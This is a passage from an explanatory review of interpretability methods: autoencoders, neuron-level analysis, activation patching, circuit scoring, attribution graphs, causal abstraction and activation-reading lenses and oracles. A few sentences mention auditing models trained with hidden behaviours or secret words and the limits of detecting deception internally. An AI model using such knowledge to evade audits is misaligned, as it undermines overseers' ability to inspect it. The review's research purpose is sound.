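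As a group, though, the unstable latents occupied a similar region of the activations from run to run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that each run ended up with different axes for the same space, much as two numbers can encode "plural" and "past tense" under any rotation of the axes. If that is right, a researcher can trust the region but should not attach much meaning to a particular latent inside it. The team also pooled latents from many runs and used the most reproducible ones to build an autoencoder that was more stable and explained no less variance.

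This is a good reply for average behaviour, but it is less reassuring about rare behaviour. If a latent matters in only one conversation in a million, removing it would barely change the average loss.

### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

A practical test of autoencoders is whether they help with a useful task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on autoencoder latents were worse at detecting harmful requests than ordinary probes on the raw activations. The gap was clearest on kinds of request that were missing from the training examples. The team decided to put less effort into autoencoders. In a 2024 report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic had been less negative about using latents in classifiers for text about biological weapons. It found that latents had advantages in a few situations but added a lot of complexity, and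 that raw activations were a strong baseline that might be preferable when accuracy matters most.

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that this comparison favours probes, since training directly on labelled examples should work better when they are available. Autoencoders may be more useful for suggesting what to look for, or when no suitable labels exist. Suppose that in the training data for a profession classifier, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A probe trained on these examples can't tell profession from gender, but a researcher could read the descriptions of the autoencoder's latents and switch off the ones that concern gender. Researchers have tried this with some success, although deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which suggests the problem was easier than it looked.

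Researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) include early experiments with autoencoders that average activations over whole turns of a conversation. But the goal has shrunk from listing everything a model represents to getting a first idea of what it might represent.

### The return to neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the early evidence against neurons as meaningful units was misleading. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could understand. Cammarata retrained the model on the same data, with the same number of weights but with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that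 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata's estimates treat a neuron's positive and negative values separately. In most recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, passes one through a nonlinear function so that it acts as a gate, and multiplies it by the other. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs, or poles, can have different roles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored.

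*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Goodfire published in November, reports measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero, the model's average loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0, that rise would mean the model gave the correct token about 6% less probability, on a geometric average.

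A post from the group inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examines this figure and extends the analysis to 23 models. The 92.2% leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active on every token and Goodfire did not touch. Once those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all of them compete in a single ranking. That is still sparse, but other models need more, and the number of neurons grows with model size. For the same 2.9% rise, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 38% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token, and the largest needs 21.5%, or about 286,000.

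No one could read an explanation with 286,000 parts. Explaining a single behaviour often takes far fewer, because it does not require everything that goes into predicting a token. In 2025, researchers at Transluce found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's choices on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, such as whether "is" or "are" should follow "The keys to the cabinet".

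### What the neuron descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to run experiments on individual neurons and describe them in words. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison. One neuron they discuss responds to Colorado, but a judge given the vaguer description "the American West" would probably do almost as well, because few random passages mention any western state. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would better test whether the neuron responds specifically to Colorado. The neuron also has a rare second role involving tornadoes, which random text would seldom reveal.

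An accuracy of 95% can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

Two other results are stronger evidence for the descriptions. Language models guided by a description wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the description had missed what the neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues also removed a neuron and replaced its activations, token by token, with values that a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The description has to supply the information that the rest of the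 network uses, so this test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than asking a judge to sort passages. However, the result applies only where the neuron is highly active. The researchers attribute most of a neuron's influence to values above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and their descriptions become less precise as activations weaken.

Neither result shows how accurate the descriptions would be on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. These tests matter because developers want explanations most when a model behaves unexpectedly.

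*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the Gospel writer John. It makes the token "John" more likely in both cases, although its inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap read such contributions with the Jacobian lens, which translates internal directions into words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

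The 1% counts only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. A neuron could contribute one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others, for example through its positive and negative values, without adding to that figure. The finding still makes neurons easier to use, because an analyst looking at a particular prompt will usually have just one contribution to interpret for each neuron. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread across neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

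Neurons had the same difficulty with detection as autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the researchers had trained into models. Since neurons need no extra training, just matching an autoencoder would be a reason to prefer them.

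### Superposition after the neuron results

These findings weaken the case that neurons are hopeless as units. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a single neuron does better by responding to two situations than to one. This remains correct, but the two situations need not be unrelated. If similar tokens tend to come next in both situations, combining them harms the model's predictions less than combining two unrelated ones. A shortage of neurons could therefore produce broad neurons instead of arbitrary ones. Cammarata describes this in versions of the image model that differ 300-fold in size, where a small version has one neuron for many kinds of car and a larger version has several more specific ones.

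Cammarata explains many of the remaining oddities by gradual growth. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the mixture was arbitrary. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that neurons explained AlexNet, another early image model, less completely than the directions along which its activations vary most. Cammarata could attribute this to the old architecture. For language models, no one has yet independently checked the 90% estimate, but inneratom-ai plans to do so.

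The restriction to strong activations is a bigger problem for the argument. When features overlap, the interference tends to appear as weak activations on units that represent something else, so a method that ignores weak activations will make a network look cleaner whether or not its features overlap. Goodfire can answer that removing the weak activations would have done more harm if they mattered. That is a fair answer for predictions on average, up to the 2.9%, but a small number of predictions could still depend heavily on weak activations.

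Neurons can be readable even if superposition occurs elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream is narrower and needs more compression, and overlap in both places would create too much noise. The neuron results are therefore direct evidence about whether neurons are usable units, but only indirect evidence about how the stream stores information.

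Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly readable units have to communicate through the stream, where their directions overlap. As a result, two units can appear strongly connected even though they are never active together. Anthropic found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. A researcher with a correct description of every neuron would still have to work out which of the apparent connections the model uses.

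## Tracing circuits and testing them by intervention

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers find and test circuits mainly by changing activations inside the model and measuring how the output changes.

### Patching one activation

The basic experiment, activation patching, needs two prompts. The first can be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes with "Mary". The second can be the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Tom and Paul, so that no name occurs twice. The researcher then takes four steps.

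1. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the first prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", say 3.5.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the saved output.
4. Let the later layers recompute, and measure the difference again.

If the difference falls to 2.5, the head's output carried information that added 1.0 to the difference in favour of "Mary". If it stays at 3.5, either the head does not matter here or another part of the model has compensated.

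The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both sentences here have the same grammar, so patching will not reveal heads that only detect that a name should come next. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the second prompt largely defines the task.

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching, which passes the changed output along chosen paths only. For example, the change can go straight to the logits while every later attention head still receives the original output. Researchers can then tell which heads affect the logits directly and which act only through other heads.

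### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching, working backwards from the logits, to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

Three heads in the last layers, which the researchers called name movers, had the largest direct effect in favour of "Mary". They read mostly from the position of "Mary" and copied the name. When the researchers passed other names through these heads' weights, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

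The next step was to find out why the name movers read from "Mary" and not from "John". Patching the paths into the name movers identified four earlier heads that read from the second "John" and direct the name movers away from that name. These four depend on heads that detect the repetition and pass on the position of the first "John". The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

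The researchers also tested what information the repetition heads pass on. If these heads encode a position, then replacing their output with output from a sentence that has other names in the same places should change little. Such replacements had less than 8% of the effect of patching the four steering heads, while outputs that encoded a different position had at least 88% of it. This is better evidence than finding that a head matters, because it tests a specific claim about what the head contributes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes causal scrubbing, which applies the same idea systematically by replacing activations with ones that the explanation treats as equivalent and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

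Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model works by discarding repeated names, it should struggle when both names are repeated. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a similar sentence about John, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The circuit leaves out the feed-forward layers, although the model could not do the task when the team removed every feed-forward layer after the first.

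### Scoring a circuit

Faithfulness, when researchers use the word for a circuit's score, measures how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and compares the result with the full model and with an "empty" circuit, in which everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model, 3.0 with only the circuit intact and 0.5 with everything ablated, faithfulness is (3.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.83. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's 3.10 by the model's 3.56, without subtracting the fully ablated value, and reported 87%. Their method would give 0.86 in the example above, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. A score can also exceed 1 if the circuit omits parts that work against the behaviour, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small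 that lower the logit of the correct name.

A circuit can be faithful and still miss much of what the model does. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A circuit without these backup heads was about as faithful as the final one.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) removes the circuit from the model and applies the formula above to what remains, which should give a score near 0. If the logit difference is still 1.1 after the removal, the score is (1.1 − 0.5) / 3.0, or 0.2, so something outside the circuit can perform part of the task. Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, in which they remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, and the two must stay similar whichever parts are chosen. Their circuit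 passed when they picked parts at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the parts whose removal would make the two differ most, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own criterion.

Minimality requires every part of the circuit to affect its performance, though the effect may appear only after other parts have been removed. All 26 heads met this requirement, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by little more than 1%.

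*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with an example why faithfulness and minimality are not enough. Two components each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Either component alone reproduces every output, which gives two perfectly faithful circuits of the same size. Intervening on the full model shows that both are wrong. When the input is 1 and a researcher sets one component to 0, the circuit containing only that component predicts an output of 0, but the full model still outputs 1.

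Comparing a circuit with random ones also helps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit outperforms all 100 of its random sets. So not just any circuit of that size would do, though a different one might be equally good. *MechRL* (2026) adds a check against circuits that people had already worked out by hand, because a program that searches for high faithfulness may find a circuit that merely exploits the score. Real circuits seldom do well on every measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

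### What to put in place of the removed parts

All these scores depend on what "removing" a part means. Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes ReLU(a + b − 4), where a comes from inside the circuit and b from outside. On the prompt of interest, a is 1 and b is 6, so the neuron's value is 3. On other prompts, b is either 2 or 6, equally often.

| Replacement for b | Value used | Neuron's value |
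|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 6 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 |
| Value from another prompt | 2 or 6 | 0 or 3, on average 1.5 |

Depending on the method, the same circuit seems to reproduce none, a third or half of the neuron's normal value. Zero is arbitrary here, since b is never zero and the neuron relies on b being well above it. Wang and colleagues suspected that this kind of reliance made their zero-ablation results noisy. The average has a similar flaw, because b is never 4 either. Training adjusted the neuron for inputs of 2 and 6, so its response to 0 or 4 may be unrelated to how the model normally works.

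Averages also keep whatever the averaged prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. If the sentences had all repeated a name, the "removed" heads would still have signalled a repetition.

Values from another prompt, or resampled values, are ones the part really produces, but they can still create a combination that never occurs. For example, some parts of the model may be processing a sentence about Mary while others supply values from a sentence about Alice.

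Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often these choices lead to the wrong circuit. They made many circuits of equal size by swapping parts in and out of published ones. They then compared the circuits in pairs, checking whether the one with the better faithfulness score also did better on new prompts. In one task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. On this task, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs with resampled values, 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros, so zero ablation was no better than chance. When zero ablation gave the worse circuit the better score, that circuit was on average about 26 percentage points less accurate than the other.

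Zero ablation is sometimes more reliable than mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions of it, mean ablation ranked the two circuits wrongly in 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation in only 3.9%. Resampling looks best overall, but the comparison favours it because the researchers also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Even so, when they compared circuits found by four automatic search methods, faithfulness measured with resampling was higher for the worse circuit in 13–24% of pairs. Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the altered inputs that the circuit receives. They selected 100 persistent errors, and restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of them.

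A reported faithfulness of 0.83 is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which ablation method was used. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly concluded that faithfulness scores reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are coarse units, and Wang and colleagues assembled their circuit largely by hand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues automated much of the process and used finer units in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from Anthropic. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.

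Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, a replacement with 10 million features predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident.

Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for one prompt at a time to bring it closer to the original. Suppose a feed-forward layer adds 5.0 to some entry of the stream, but the transcoder adds only 4.2. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, includes an error term of 0.8 to make up the difference. It also freezes the attention shares and the rescaling at their original values. Its output then matches the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this holds only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific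 to it. Since the correction guarantees the match, the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to "DAG". A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. By default, this removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

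Error terms have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. Sometimes this hides most of the computation. When a request for malware was written with scrambled letters and capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

Two scores measure how much is missing. The graph's completeness score, which differs from a circuit's completeness, is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt. It is usually lower because gaps compound along a path. If each of three steps is 80% accounted for, only about half (0.8³) of the influence leads back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness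 and 0.61 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building such graphs, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

Neither score measures what the graphs miss because the attention shares are frozen. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature on option B that marks it as correct, but doesn't show why the model attended to that option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention shares in terms of pairs of features and adds these explanations to the graphs. The graphs also show only active features, although an answer sometimes depends on the model suppressing a feature, such as one for "can't answer".

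A more basic worry is that the transcoder may reach the right outputs by a different route from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. So a graph is more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain. They treat graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they then test by changing features in the original model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

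### Matching a model to an algorithm

A researcher can also begin with a possible algorithm and look for it in the model. To add 17 and 25, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries 1, and adds the carried 1 to the tens to get 42. If a language model adds this way, some part of its activations should hold the carried digit.

An interchange intervention tests this, as in an example from Mueller and colleagues. Adding 30 and 47 carries a 0. If the algorithm uses that 0 when adding 17 and 25, which should carry a 1, it answers 32 instead of 42. The researcher then runs the language model on both sums, copies the activations thought to hold the carried digit from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run, and checks whether the model also answers 32. The test is demanding because merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce exactly that wrong answer.

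The general idea is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a model if the model's activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching activations. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

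A model may not store a variable in particular entries of an activation, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. This method trains a rotation of the activation so that a few of the rotated entries behave as much like the variable as possible. The search has a clear target, but it can find only algorithms that researchers have already proposed.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

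Even an explanation with perfect scores may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, including these two.

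| A, B | Method 1: "A or B", "A and B" | Method 2: "A but not B", "B but not A" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Method 1 outputs 1 when its first intermediate value is 1 and its second is 0. Method 2 outputs 1 when either of its intermediate values is 1. The two methods always give the same output, but when both inputs are 1, their intermediate values are opposite.

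In the trained network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Some of this variety comes from how one labels a neuron. A neuron that adds A and B takes the value 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0 as "on", and "A and B" if we count only 2. Both labels are consistent with its activity. Arguably, the neuron just computes a sum and the ambiguity comes from insisting on yes-or-no labels, but that choice of labels does not account for the 85 circuits.

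Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

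These counts probably overstate the difficulty for language models in one respect. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so different computations can easily agree on all of them. A language model can be tested on far more varied prompts. But language models also have far more parts to choose from, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

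### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the matching procedure can itself create a fit. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations or similar linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and there is evidence that models store some information non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, essentially any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. They assume, among other things, that different prompts always produce different activations and that, at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.

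Intuitively, a powerful enough map can identify the prompt from the activation, run the algorithm on that prompt itself, and choose a new activation that makes the network give the required answer. The network then contributes little more than a record of the prompt and a way of producing each answer.

This also happened in practice. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights to test an algorithm for the task about Mary and John. The algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the answer. Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet flexible maps achieved near-perfect interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Similarly, sparse autoencoders can get good description scores on randomised models.

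One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-weight model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that models store information linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Another reply is to demand that a map generalise. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, although the same kind of map had done well on unseen sentences with familiar names. The check is useful and easy to add, but the test data has to differ from the training data in the right way.

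Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring an explanation to pass several tests that can catch different errors. They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour, and doesn't have to be unique. This view is reasonable if people use the explanation only for tested kinds of change. It is riskier for repairs. In the example with two copying components, a developer who believed that only the first mattered could delete it and find the behaviour unchanged.

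### What the benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, to compare methods on the same tasks, models and pairs of prompts. For circuits, it measures faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One score, CMD, is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. Another, CPR, is the average faithfulness, so methods score higher when they find the parts that help the model do the task.

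Patching every connection separately takes one run per connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much the output would change with a tiny change in each activation. EAP-IG, a refined version that averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts, did best overall. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The last column of the table scores how well each method recovers that circuit, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance.

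| Method | CMD, indirect-object task in GPT-2 small | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, values from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The results differ sharply between the columns, which come from different models. Patching each connection gives the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but the worst recovery of the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have done worse because it was given fewer examples. They add that measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

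CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to read. It weights each range of sizes by its width, so circuits with up to 1% of the connections determine only about 1% of the score. A method whose circuits reproduced nothing at 1% and everything from 2% upwards would score about 0.015, so a low CMD is weak evidence that a readable circuit exists.

Distributed alignment search did best at finding an algorithm's variables, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the raw entries of an activation. The search gave good evidence that models answering multiple-choice questions first represent the position of the right option and then retrieve its letter. The evidence that models represent the carried digit when adding was weak. Results for Gemma-2-2B were at chance, and even the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B gave only 65% interchange accuracy. The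 models may add in some other way, or they may store the digit in a form that a linear map cannot find.

Researchers competed on the benchmark later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods improved results, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to another. These gains were often small, and no method was best on every measure.

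The gains were larger for variables. On a task about the country a city belongs to, non-linear methods raised average accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B from 58% to 70%. On the carried digit, the one non-linear method tested averaged 53%, compared with 54% for the linear search. Arad and colleagues, citing Sutter and colleagues, warn that non-linear methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

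## Translating internal activity into words

Much of the work described so far goes into naming things, but several newer methods turn an activation directly into words. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, gives the example of asking the language model Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. It presumably works out "spider" before "eight", so a good translation of its activations should include the word "spider".

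### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The oldest of these methods is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published in 2020. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, then rescales and unembeds it as if it were the output of the last layer. This gives each token a score, and the researcher reads the few tokens that score highest. The method takes very little compute, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer.

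Suppose a stream has two numbers. At layer 10, the model stores "spider" in the first, so the stream is (1, 0). Later layers move this information to the second number, which the unembedding table maps to "spider". At layer 10, the second number is still 0, so the logit lens lists whatever token the table associates with the first number instead.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which corrects for such moves. A Jacobian is a table of small effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream per small change in one number of the intermediate stream. In the example it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which the unembedding reads as "spider". In symbols:

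J = average of (∂ final stream at t′ / ∂ stream at t)

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, t is its position, t′ is the same position or a later one, W is the unembedding table, norm is the final rescaling, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" makes "eight" more likely, but in most texts it has no such effect, so the average should mainly keep the tendency to say "spider". An earlier method, the tuned lens, fits a table for each layer to the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early, which is less useful for finding the intermediate step.

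The Jacobian lens's output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in its basic form the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions give very noisy effects that distort the average, so the new version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. It also uses a different rule for tracing effects backwards through the layers and filters out spurious tokens. It still produces one table per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

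### A small workspace

The Jacobian lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation by adding up a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, and treat the sum as the part of the activation that the model could readily put into words. This part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. The researchers compare this part to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a small share of its information widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

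In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". This result is not very surprising, because the lens picks directions for their effect on output.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers recorded how the model represents a concept and split the record into the part made of word directions, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. The word part brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the pure lens directions. The 5% fell to zero when they stopped the concept from re-entering the word part in later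 layers. In an invited set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports replicating some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model.

The model seems to use the same directions to reason silently. When Sonnet was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". With the word part suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

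A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet continued a passage set in the past, it chose suitable words, but "past" was not among the lens's top tokens at any position. The word appeared once the researchers asked when the events took place. So even if "deception" is missing from the lens, a developer can't rule out that the model is acting on something like it.

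### Asking questions of an activation

Readers still have to interpret a list of tokens. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each question contains a placeholder, and the program adds the activation to the oracle's residual stream at that position. Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the oracles train on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained, and on predicting the tokens around the activation.

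Anthropic tested the oracles on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and an oracle could extract the word from the model's activations. Larger and more varied training sets improved performance. However, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation, which the training on nearby tokens encourages. *Building better activation oracles* reports later changes that made the oracles easier to use, but calls the gains in capability marginal.

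Questions can also suggest their own answers. If an auditor asks whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes because that sounds plausible. An unprompted description that mentions Russian is better evidence. Unprompted descriptions also help because auditors often don't know what to ask.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

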